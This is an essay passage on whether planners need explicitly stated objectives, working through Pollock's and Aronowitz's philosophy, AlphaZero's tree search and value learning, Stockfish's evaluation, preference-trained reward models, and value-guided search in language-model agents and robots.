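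Pollock does think that a table, or any other stored ranking, would be hopeless as a design for a real mind. Suppose that 150 yes-or-no features of the world matter to someone. These have 2¹⁵⁰ complete combinations, or about 10⁴⁵, while he cites an estimate that human memory holds around a billion bits. Storing a value for each setting of each feature takes only 300 entries, plus exceptions like the pickle. A bare ranking can't be compressed this way, because positions in a ranking can't be added together. This is a decent argument that people store something like quantities of value, but it rests on the limits of memory, not on the axioms, and people could feel these quantities without ever stating them.

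### Values in the choice of options

Inferring a utility function from choices also requires knowing what the chooser took the options to be. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz credits this point to the philosopher Johanna Thoma and argues that the options themselves can contain values.

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, a woman who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha now rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy, and her feelings and conversation are thoroughly secular. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked "spicy or not?" instead, she might well eat something else. She also counts days from sunset and sets Shabbat apart from the rest of the week. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, and that in one sense she still holds the values she has disavowed.

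The argument depends on the fact that nobody can consider every detail of the world when planning. A planner has to divide possible situations and actions into a manageable number of kinds, a division Aronowitz calls a state space. This division affects which plan ranks highest, even if everything else about the planner stays the same.

In some agents, the division merely reflects values located elsewhere. Aronowitz imagines a designer building robots for hedge mazes. The designer fixes each robot's reward, then picks the division that leads to the best plans, with a penalty for the computation it requires. A robot that trims hedges has to represent their height, while one that finds its way out needs only a floor plan. An observer who saw only the divisions could guess which robot was which, but the robots' values would still lie entirely in their rewards, because the designer chose the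 divisions to suit those rewards.

People also divide experience into events for reasons other than their current goals. Aronowitz cites an experiment in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely to press it when something changed direction, a point at which French tends to use a new verb and German keeps the same one. This is evidence that language shapes how people divide events, independently of what they currently want. The experiment didn't test whether abandoned values have a similar lasting influence, and Aronowitz says she knows of no study that has. She infers that they do from the finding that stored memories are often slow to update, so Masha's case is plausible but hypothetical.

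A further claim is that the old division is part of what Masha values. Aronowitz compares her with Hamza, who cares about birds and always picks the option that is best for them. When he shops for windows, he sorts them into single-pane and double-pane, although he knows that visible coatings matter much more to birds. The usual diagnosis is that Hamza values birds and has divided up the options badly. Aronowitz thinks that if he keeps doing this, he is ambivalent about birds, and could become consistent by changing either his categories or his stated concern. She wants to allow for both because categories sometimes improve on explicit values. Someone who picks up a bird-lover's way of sorting the world may gain a reason to start caring about birds, though Aronowitz is unsure whether that verdict is intuitive.

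A sceptic could say that Masha just has a habit. One way to test this would be to point it out to her. If she then readily orders a cheeseburger, "habit" seems like the right word, but if she finds that she would rather not, Aronowitz's description fits better. Even a habit would limit how much a stated objective could help her. Suppose Masha tells a planner that she wants lunch to be cheap, filling and tasty, and gives it a list of possible meals. If she made the list by thinking of meat dishes and then of dairy dishes, she may have left out lasagne. The planner would then never suggest lasagne, even though it scored every meal on the list correctly.

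## AlphaZero: planning on a learned estimate of winning

Pollock's account of likings explains how unstated evaluations could rank plans, but not how good those plans would be. We can test this in chess because it is easy to tell which of two players is stronger, and because some chess programs evaluate positions with a formula people wrote while others use a network trained on experience. The best-known program with a learned evaluation is AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself.

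### A formula and a network

DeepMind tested AlphaZero against Stockfish, a free program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how Stockfish evaluated positions at the time. Its programmers had chosen a long list of features, including the value of each side's pieces (which players call material), how freely the pieces could move, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. Each feature φᵢ had a weight wᵢ, which the programmers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The score of a position s was the weighted sum

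score(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + …

A much simpler formula might give White 1 point for each extra pawn and subtract 0.4 for each open file beside White's king. If White is a pawn up with two open files beside the king, the score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Someone who finds this too optimistic can point to the 0.4 and propose 0.6 instead, which gives −0.2. The formula planner had the same advantage on the trip to the airport, since people could dispute a specific number.

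A formula like this gives a badly wrong score in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen has just taken a pawn and Black is about to take the queen, a count of the pieces still puts White a pawn ahead. Stockfish therefore played out any pending captures and checks before applying the formula.

AlphaZero has no list of features and weights. Its network takes a position s and returns two things:

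(p, v) = f(s)

Here p holds the policy's probability for each move, and v is the position's estimated value. A draw counts as 0, so a v of 0.4 could mean a 40 percent chance of winning with draws otherwise, or a 70 percent chance of winning and a 30 percent chance of losing. The network's input is a set of grids showing where each kind of piece stands in the current position and the previous seven, plus a few facts that the rules depend on, such as whether castling is still legal. No grid records king safety, so if it affects v, that's because training adjusted the network's weights to make it do so.

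### One search cycle

AlphaZero chooses moves using Monte Carlo tree search, rather than simply playing the move its network gives the highest probability. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time, with 800 simulations per move during training. The method comes from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that played only Go, and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) explains how it works. For every move a from a position s in the tree, the program stores the network's probability P(s,a), the number of visits N(s,a), and Q(s,a), the average of the values found so far in simulations that passed through that move. Each simulation has four steps.

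1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest selection score, then does the same in the next position, until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds the new position and its legal moves to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** The network returns p and v for the new position. If the game is over there, the rules supply the result instead.
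4. **Backup.** The program carries v back along the path. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the average including the new value, with the sign reversed wherever it was the opponent's turn.

Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, give the selection score as

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where N(s) counts visits to the position and c is a constant. The Q term favours moves that have turned out well. The other term favours moves that the network rates as likely, and it shrinks as the program visits them. After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest Q, because one overoptimistic estimate can give a barely explored move an excellent average.

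Suppose White can take a pawn (move A) or make a quiet rook move (move B). The network assigns a probability of 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. Let c be 1, let untried moves start with a Q of 0, and let N(s) start at 1, since the network has evaluated the current position once. All values are from White's point of view.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move explored | New value | Q(A) | Q(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
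| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | A | +0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.42 | A | −0.6 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.52 | B | +0.2 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.50 | B | +0.3 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.47 | B | +0.1 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.38 | A | −0.5 | −0.23 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.40 | B | +0.2 | −0.23 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.37 | B | +0.2 | −0.23 | 0.20 |

The network values the position right after White takes the pawn at +0.4. Simulation 2 goes one move further and reaches a reply, perhaps a knight fork, after which the same network returns −0.6. Most of the later simulations then explore the rook move. After eight simulations, the rook move has five visits and the pawn capture has three, so AlphaZero would play the rook move. The network itself didn't change during the search. It overrated the capture when the fork was still a move away, and it gave a much lower value once the fork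 was on the board.

This happens in real positions too. *Diversifying AI* (2023) tested AlphaZero on chess puzzles by the physicist Roger Penrose. In one, White has two legal moves, and both lead to a draw. The network's raw value was too high, and search brought it down to a draw.

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which scores each move on the assumption that both sides then play their best moves. In the fork example, it would have scored the capture at −0.6 as soon as it evaluated the reply, while AlphaZero's average was still −0.1. Averaging takes longer to lower the score of a bad move, but it is less affected by errors in the evaluator. If the −0.6 had been the network's mistake, alpha-beta search would have carried the whole error back to the current position. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero can use an error-prone network because errors tend to cancel when the search averages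 over many positions.

### How self-play supplies the targets

The network starts with random weights, so at first p and v mean nothing. AlphaZero plays games against itself, searching before every move, and stores three things for each position: the position itself, the share of visits that each move received (π), and the final result of the game for the player to move (z). Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

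l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the moves a.

The first term compares the predicted result with the actual one. If v is 0.3 and the player wins, the term is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. If the player loses, it is (−1 − 0.3)² = 1.69. Over many games, the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average result. If players win 60 percent of the games from similar positions, draw 20 percent and lose 20 percent, training pushes v towards 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

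The middle term trains the policy to match the search. In the example, the visits give π = 0.375 for the pawn capture and 0.625 for the rook move, while p was 0.7 and 0.3. With natural logarithms the term is 0.89, and it would fall to 0.66 if p matched π exactly. After training, the network will give the rook move a higher probability in similar positions before any search begins, so the search can use its simulations to look further ahead. The last term, with a small constant λ, discourages large weights so that the network doesn't just memorize its games.

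The policy can therefore improve only when the search's results differ from it. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that searches that use little compute and mostly repeat the network's initial move probabilities may produce many positions but little new information about which moves are good. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search and picks moves in proportion to their visits, so that it sometimes plays moves it would otherwise neglect.

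DeepMind's chess version trained for about nine hours on 44 million games. That sounds quick, but 5,000 specialized processors were generating the games.

### The matches, and how engines evaluate now

AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish was the first clear demonstration that a learned evaluation could beat the best hand-written one in chess. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reports a main match of 1,000 games, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero also won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

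The comparison doesn't prove that AlphaZero's evaluation made the difference, because the two programs also used different search methods and ran on different hardware. AlphaZero's network needed processors that Stockfish couldn't use. In the games, AlphaZero repeatedly gave up pieces for long-term advantages, which is some evidence that its evaluation mattered. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network, also found that AlphaZero put less emphasis on material.

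Stockfish's later development is better evidence. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network alongside the hand-written evaluation formula but kept their own style of search. Since version 15.1, Stockfish's scores have been on a scale tied to the likelihood of winning; before that, +1 meant an advantage worth one pawn. In 2024, with version 16.1, the developers removed the hand-written formula entirely.

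Stockfish is still the leading engine. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, it has won twelve seasons of TCEC's main championship in a row. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, uses a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions. Its developers rescored those positions with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. Leela remains a serious rival, and *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela won several elite tournaments in which Stockfish also played.

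So learned evaluation replaced the formula, though AlphaZero's style of search didn't replace the older one. People still choose some of the inputs that Stockfish's network receives. Version 18 added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. These choices are judgements about what is relevant, much like the categories Masha uses when she plans lunch. But training, rather than a person, determines how many points to deduct for a threatened knight.

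### What search adds to the evaluation

Switching off the search tests whether planning is still necessary when the network evaluates positions so well. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela in three forms each. The policy player makes the move with the highest probability. The value player looks one move ahead, scoring the position after each legal move and picking the best. The full player runs 400 simulations.

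| Engine | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The numbers are Elo ratings, on which a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 75 percent. AlphaZero's lead of 478 points over its own value player corresponds to about 94 percent. Search also helped it solve tactical puzzles, where the policy player got 56 percent right, the value player 82 percent and the full player 96 percent. The rating gap from adding search was even larger in Go, where Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero's raw network at 3,055 and the same network with search at 5,185.

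These comparisons understate what search contributes, because the policy was trained to copy the improved move probabilities that search produced. A network trained on the results of search can play well with little or no search of its own. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on about 15 billion move evaluations that Stockfish had produced by searching. The network reached grandmaster level against people in fast online games while looking no further than its own next move, but it was still about 400 rating points weaker than the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using its policy alone.

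A policy player can play excellent chess without planning, so excellent chess alone doesn't show that a system plans. AlphaZero is useful for the argument because it does plan, and planning makes it play much better.

### Errors in the learned estimate

AlphaZero learns its value, an estimate of how a game will turn out, from games in which it deliberately made random moves. Willemsen and colleagues argue that this distorts the estimate. AlphaZero always plays its most visited move in a real match, but in training it sometimes plays worse ones, and the result z then lowers the estimate for every earlier position in the game, including good ones.

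They show the problem with a corridor in which an agent can move right, up or down. Reaching the far end earns a reward of 0.1, moving up ends the game with 0, and moving down ends it with −1. The best policy is to go right every time. But suppose the corridor takes eight moves, and exploration makes the agent go up 5 percent of the time and down another 5 percent. It reaches the end with a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent, and moves down with a probability of about 28 percent. Its average return is roughly 0.04 − 0.28 = −0.24. If it learns from these results, it will learn to move up immediately and end the game with 0 rather than try to reach the far end.

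Willemsen and colleagues propose replacing the final result as the target for v. Their method follows the most visited moves down the search tree and uses the network's value at the last position, which leaves out the exploratory moves. After 40,000 practice games in the corridor, it was the only one of four methods that favored moving right at every step. It had also visited the last stretch 540 times, compared with 14 for the original method. In Connect Four and a small version of the board game Breakthrough, the original method learned more slowly and ended up weaker than all three alternatives, which hardly differed from one another. These were small experiments with 100 simulations per move, and they don't show how much the distortion matters in chess. They do show that a correctly stated objective, here the reward for reaching the end of the corridor, can still produce a wrong learned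 estimate.

Lin, Lake and Ma (2024), in *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero*, trained agents by AlphaZero's method on four-in-a-row, a game that psychologists use to study human planning. The agents played well but failed 93 percent of the puzzles. An earlier version of the study, also by Lin and colleagues, gives more detail. The eight best agents were rated, on average, about 90 Elo points above the strongest human player. The puzzles were 92 positions in which the player to move could force a win within five moves by making a series of threats. In some, the agent blocked its opponent's pieces when it should have been building threats of its own. Classifiers trained to look for familiar patterns in the network's activity detected three-in-a-row but not two-in-a-row. When the researchers added a value function based on features that people use, including two-in-a-row, the agents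 solved more puzzles.

The 93 percent figure calls for some caution. The earlier version reported a failure rate of 45 percent, and the gain from the added features was 13 percent there and 15 percent in the later one. The agents were also small reproductions that played 100 games between updates, compared with DeepMind's 44 million. AlphaZero's training target also doesn't reward speed. A win in five moves and a win in fifteen both count as +1, so an agent that misses the quick win but keeps a winning position fails the puzzle but can still earn the full +1.

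Still, other evidence supports the basic finding that a strong player can play poorly in particular positions. Connect Four is a solved game, so researchers can check every move against perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) did this and found that AlphaZero learned to play strongly but did not reliably play perfectly. AlphaZero may play some positions poorly partly because it seldom reaches them in self-play. *Diversifying AI* found that AlphaZero's estimates of difficult chess puzzles improved when it could train from the puzzle positions.

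In Nim, a hand-written evaluation easily beats a learned one. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short rule identifies every losing position. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of 1s, the player to move loses against correct play. For example, heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11, with two 1s in each column, so the player to move loses. The rule is easy to apply to any number of heaps, but *Impartial Games* (2022) found that with only seven, the value estimates of an AlphaZero-style learner drifted towards random guessing. Changing one heap by a single counter can turn a win into a loss, so a position's resemblance to earlier ones is a poor guide to its value.

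### Where AlphaZero's objective is stated

AlphaZero does have an explicit objective, and it's easy to find. The rules of chess specify which finished games are won, lost or drawn, and DeepMind's engineers assigned +1, −1 and 0 to those results. That scoring supplies z in training. It also scores any simulation that reaches the end of a game. (The rules do a further job during search, since they determine which moves are legal and what position each one leads to, so AlphaZero's predictions come from them as well.)

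The engineers had to make some choices, such as counting very long training games as draws and deciding what a draw is worth. They set its value at 0, which makes a certain draw exactly as good as an even chance of winning or losing. Suppose a player can take a draw or try an attack that wins 40 percent of the time and otherwise loses. The attack is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so AlphaZero should take the draw. In a tournament that awards three points for a win and one for a draw, the attack is better because it earns 1.2 points on average. To adapt AlphaZero to that tournament, an engineer would change the value of a draw from 0 to −1/3 and train the network again.

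Nobody could make a change like that to how AlphaZero values bishops, because the program contains no number for what a bishop is worth. An engineer who disagreed with its evaluation could only add training games or alter the network. By Cummins's test, the final objective is explicit to the engineers, but the grounds for rating one unfinished position above another are not explicit to anyone.

One could object that the value network v is only a faster way to evaluate positions by the stated objective. Given unlimited time, the search could follow every line to checkmate or a draw and score it by the rules, so it would not need the network's estimates.

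v estimates how the game would go, and it can be mistaken only because there is a correct answer. But calculating that answer is far too large a task to carry out, and a few hundred simulations from the middle of a game will rarely reach the end. When AlphaZero ranks two moves at that stage, the ranking comes almost entirely from the network. Without the network, the program could still use the rules to recognize checkmate, but it couldn't play good chess.

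One version of the claim that planners need stated ends is that somebody must be able to state what makes one unfinished plan better than another. AlphaZero refutes this version, because it ranks unfinished plans better than any person can, by a criterion that neither it nor its designers can state. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that somebody must state what counts as success in the end, because DeepMind's engineers did state it. The case also leaves open whether a learned evaluation would be any good without such a statement to learn from. AlphaZero had 44 million finished games to learn from, each with an indisputable result. Someone planning a good evening has at most a few thousand past evenings to learn from, and often isn't sure how good they were.

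### The same arrangement in mathematics

AlphaZero's approach, which combines an explicit definition of winning with a learned evaluation of positions, now works far beyond board games. Several programs use it to prove theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The position is a list of statements still to prove, and a move is a tactic, a command that proves a statement or breaks it into simpler ones. DeepMind's AlphaProof added an AlphaZero-style value network to this kind of search. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), AlphaProof was part of the system that reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Aristotle* (2025) describes another prover that searches with a learned value function, and *Reap* (2026) builds a search like AlphaProof's into Lean itself.

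The stated objective is especially easy to see in *NanoProof* (2026), an open prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. Lean runs each tactic as soon as the network proposes it, and the program discards the invalid ones. When every statement has a proof, the reward is −d, where d is the proof's depth, the number of steps along its longest branch. Suppose one tactic splits "P and Q" into two statements, and proving P then takes two more steps while proving Q takes five. The longest branch has six steps, so the reward is −6. A proof whose longest branch has four steps would earn −4 and count as better.

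AlphaProof applies its learned value to unfinished proofs. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a value close to 0 means the proof is nearly complete, while a large negative value means it has a long way to go or has reached a dead end. No formula gives the signs of a dead end, so the network has to learn them from attempts that succeeded or failed.

A prover's objective is also narrower than what mathematicians usually want. Lean can check that a proof is valid, and a program can count its steps, but people also prefer proofs that explain why a theorem is true. Two proofs of the same depth can differ greatly in how well they explain, and nobody has written a formula that scores this.

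## Reward models: scoring plans when nobody can write the objective

Many tasks have goals that people can recognize but can't define. A mathematician, for example, can often tell which of two proofs explains more without being able to define a good explanation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. Writing a reward for it would require a formula that turns the robot's sensor readings into a measure of how well it is doing. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but that doesn't help much if the robot's body is nothing like a person's. Judging the result is easier, so engineers can collect people's judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and use its score where AlphaZero used the result of the game.

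### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues used this method to teach a backflip to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Hopper started by moving at random. From time to time, the program showed a person two clips of Hopper moving, each one to two seconds long. The person picked the clip that looked more like a backflip, marked the two as equally good, or marked them as impossible to compare, in which case the program ignored the pair. A neural network learned from these choices to score the robot's movements, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted Hopper's policy to increase the total score. These steps ran at the same time, so as Hopper improved, the person saw better attempts and the network learned to tell those apart too.

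After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright. Meanwhile, Hopper practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

OpenAI also tried an explicit objective. Its researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula, which multiplied the robot's speed of backward rotation by

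1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint activity + 0.05 × backward slide

This worked, but OpenAI found the resulting flip much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons. There was no formula for elegance, so this was another judgement by eye, made by people who hoped that learning from comparisons would work.

For a stricter test, Christiano and colleagues took tasks that already had a reward formula and hid the formula from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents that learned from 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the real reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents improved on most of them, but they never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing to watch.

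However, Hopper's policy picks each movement without predicting where it leads, so it doesn't plan. The experiment shows that people can convey a goal by comparing examples, but whether a planner could use the resulting scores depends on what the scores mean.

### From choices to scores

A person who prefers clip A to clip B hasn't given either clip a number. To get numbers, Christiano and colleagues used a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each option a positive strength s, and the probability that a person picks A over B is A's share of the total:

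P(A preferred to B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

An option with a strength of 3 therefore beats an option with a strength of 1 three times out of four. A neural network's output can be negative, so it is convenient to write each strength as e raised to a score r, which is always positive:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

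where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. The model predicts that people will pick A about 73 percent of the time. Chess ratings work in much the same way, and a gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points. For a clip, r(A) is the sum of the network's scores for each moment in it.

Training adjusts the network to make the choices that people actually made more probable. The loss for each comparison is

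−ln P(the option the person picked)

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. A surprising choice therefore changes the network more than an expected one. If people pick A nine times out of ten, the average loss is lowest when the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. People occasionally mistakenly pick the worse clip, even when the other is far better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one choice in ten is random, so the predicted probability never goes above 95 percent.

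These formulas depend only on the gap between the scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would predict the same choices as 1.2 and 0.2, so the comparisons can't determine which pair is right, and a score of zero has no particular meaning. In AlphaZero, by contrast, zero stands for an even result. A reward model trained on comparisons of evenings out could rank dinner above the film, but its scores wouldn't show whether either is better than staying at home unless the comparisons had included staying at home.

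The lack of a fixed zero for the scores can also affect behaviour. Suppose someone adds 1 to the score of every step. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so their comparison doesn't change. But an attempt that lasts 50 steps gains 50 points while one that lasts 20 gains only 20, so an agent that could choose between them would have a reason to prolong its attempts. This problem didn't arise in the 2017 experiments because Christiano and colleagues made every attempt run for a fixed time. They did so for a different reason, to prevent early endings, such as those triggered by a fall, from giving the agent a hint about its task.

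Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when they compared clips than when they gave absolute scores.

The method soon spread from robots to text. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes four steps: train a language model to write summaries, have people compare pairs of summaries, train a reward model on the comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write summaries that score higher. The reward model gives each whole summary a single score.

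### Finished answers and unfinished ones

A planner has to choose among unfinished plans, so a score for finished ones doesn't immediately help. Suppose a program is choosing between two openings for a wedding toast, and a reward model scores complete toasts. If the program begins with a risky joke, half of the endings it would write lead to a score of 3 and half to −1, so the average is 1. If it begins plainly, every ending leads to a score of 1.5, so the plain opening is better on average.

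A value model is a network that predicts this average. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) writes the relationship as

V(opening) = E[ r(finished text) | opening ]

where the average runs over the ways the language model might continue. This is the same idea as the value of a chess position, with the reward model's score in place of the game's result.

Scoring the two openings with the reward model itself is risky. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained by the Bradley–Terry method on complete texts may assign arbitrary scores to partial ones. The training loss includes only the scores of complete texts, so two networks could give every complete toast the same score, and therefore have the same loss, but score the openings very differently.

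People could in principle compare openings too, but an unfinished toast is hard to judge. The same paper suggests giving each opening the label of the full text it came from, so that every opening of a preferred toast counts as preferred. The network can learn from these labels, but *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) shows that it may then favour openings with worse endings. Its scores depend on the endings in the dataset. If professional comedians wrote most of the toasts that begin with jokes, the network will rate joke openings highly, even if the program finishing the toast isn't funny.

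The theorem leaves open how badly reward models do in practice. *Cascade Reward Sampling* reports that they remain accurate on segments that are complete in meaning, where their scores come close to the value function. A reward model might therefore be usable at the end of a paragraph but unreliable in the middle of a sentence. A planner that works in paragraphs may not need a separate value model, though one that works in smaller steps probably does.

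The value of an opening also depends on what the planner will do next. If the program can write four endings for the joke and keep the best, all four will fail only one time in sixteen, so the expected best score is 3 × 15/16 − 1/16 = 2.75, well above the plain opening's 1.5. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, define value as the expected best score from a given number of attempts. Their program writes a few endings for each of several openings, uses the highest scores to estimate how good the best of many endings would be, and uses its remaining computation on the most promising opening. With the same amount of computing, it found higher-scoring responses than a program that wrote complete responses independently and kept the best. However, the scores came from the same learned reward model that guided the search,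 and a search can raise a reward model's score without improving the text.

### Searching with a value model

Averaging sampled endings for every opening is slow, so engineers usually train a network to predict the average. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) explains how to do this without anyone judging the intermediate steps of a solution. Engineers give the network unfinished solutions, each labeled by whether its final answer was right, and train it to predict the label. If 30 out of 100 solutions that reach a similar point end correctly, the best prediction there is 0.3, for the same reason that AlphaZero's estimate settles on the average result of similar positions.

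*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) labeled 2.5 million pieces of reasoning written by language models. It gave every token (a word or part of a word) in a piece the same label: right, wrong, or unfinished because the text ran too long.

*KARL* (2026) applies the method to agents that answer questions by searching large collections of documents. The agent writes queries, reads what comes back, and finally gives an answer. With a value model, the procedure is as follows:

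1. The agent writes two candidates for its next step, such as two different queries.
2. The value model estimates, for each candidate, the probability that the agent will end up with a correct answer.
3. The agent takes the step with the higher estimate and reads the result.
4. It repeats this until it reaches an answer.
5. The program runs the whole procedure several times and lets the answers vote, with each vote weighted by the value model's estimate for that run.

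Suppose one run answers "Leipzig" with an estimate of 0.9, and two runs answer "Dresden" with estimates of 0.3 and 0.4. Dresden would win a simple majority vote, but Leipzig wins the weighted vote by 0.9 to 0.7.

*OVM* calls this kind of procedure planning because it looks to the future. Under the definition used here, that is true in some cases and doubtful in others. Adding a sentence to a mathematical argument produces the same text plus that sentence, so the program can construct the exact result of each candidate and compare the results by their values. This is planning one step ahead. *KARL*'s agent has to choose between queries before seeing what they return. Its value model learned which queries tend to lead to correct answers, but the agent doesn't separately predict what the documents contain, so this is closer to choosing the highest-scoring action.

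### Gains and costs in recent systems

On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with short answers, value-guided search with weighted voting reached 70.4 percent, while *KARL*'s model for this task scored 57.0 percent in single runs. Much of the improvement must come from running the procedure many times, but weighted voting also beat simple majority voting, so the value model's estimates contributed. The agents also found more of the relevant documents, although nobody had trained the value model to predict that. The main drawback is the extra computation, since ten runs with two candidates per step generate roughly twenty times as many steps as one ordinary run.

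In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a version that needs no trained value model. At each turn, one language model, the generator, proposes several commands, and a second, the selector, picks one to run. The researchers tested two generators and two selectors on 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The ranges below cover the two selectors.

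| Generator | Candidates per turn | Tasks solved | Average turns | Tokens, relative to one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 69.5 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 41.0–41.2 | 3.6–3.9 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 33.9–36.8 | 5.6–6.3 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 64.9 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 40.4–40.5 | 5.2–5.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34.0–34.3 | 8.2–8.7 |

The agents solved more tasks in far fewer turns, but used many more tokens. For K2-Horizon, eight candidates used more tokens than four and solved slightly fewer tasks. Both selectors were also stronger agents than either generator, so part of the gain may come from a better model helping a worse one. Bhandari and colleagues didn't test a selector weaker than its generator, which would have helped to separate this effect from the benefit of selection itself.

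Robots provide a clearer case of planning because a simulator can predict what each movement would do. *V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) starts with a network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as moving the ketchup to the basket, and outputs movements. An earlier system had added tree search to this network but had no learned estimate of value. *V-VLAPS* adds a small value network trained on the robot's past attempts. Every state in a failed attempt has a target of 0. In a successful attempt, the target is 0.99 raised to the number of decisions still to go, so it is about 0.90 ten decisions from success and about 0.37 a hundred decisions away. The search then favours movements that lead to high-value states, much as AlphaZero's does.

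Without any search, the robot completed 60.2 percent of the tasks. Search raised this to 87.4 percent with ten minutes per attempt, and adding the value network made no difference to that average. With half an hour per attempt, the robot completed 91.6 percent with the value network and 88.4 percent without it. Failures on three hard tasks help explain the difference between the two time limits. Of the value-guided robot's 15 failures on these tasks at the ten-minute limit, 13 happened because the search ran out of time before the robot had made any move. In those cases the value network rated all the available movements between −0.01 and 0.02. The goal was too far off for the network to distinguish between them, so its estimates could help only once the search had got closer.

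Haddawy and Hanks found a similar problem with a black box that scores only finished outcomes. A value model can score unfinished plans, but its scores may not differ where the planner needs them to. The robots also had an unusual advantage, because Ren and colleagues tested them in the same simulator the robots used for planning. A robot in a real kitchen would have to plan with a less accurate model of the world.

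### What people still state

In each of these results, the learned part predicts success on an explicit test, as AlphaZero's does. *KARL*'s search questions have reference answers, the command-line tasks come with tests of the final result, and the simulator can check whether the ketchup is in the basket. None of these results therefore shows that a planner can work without a stated goal.

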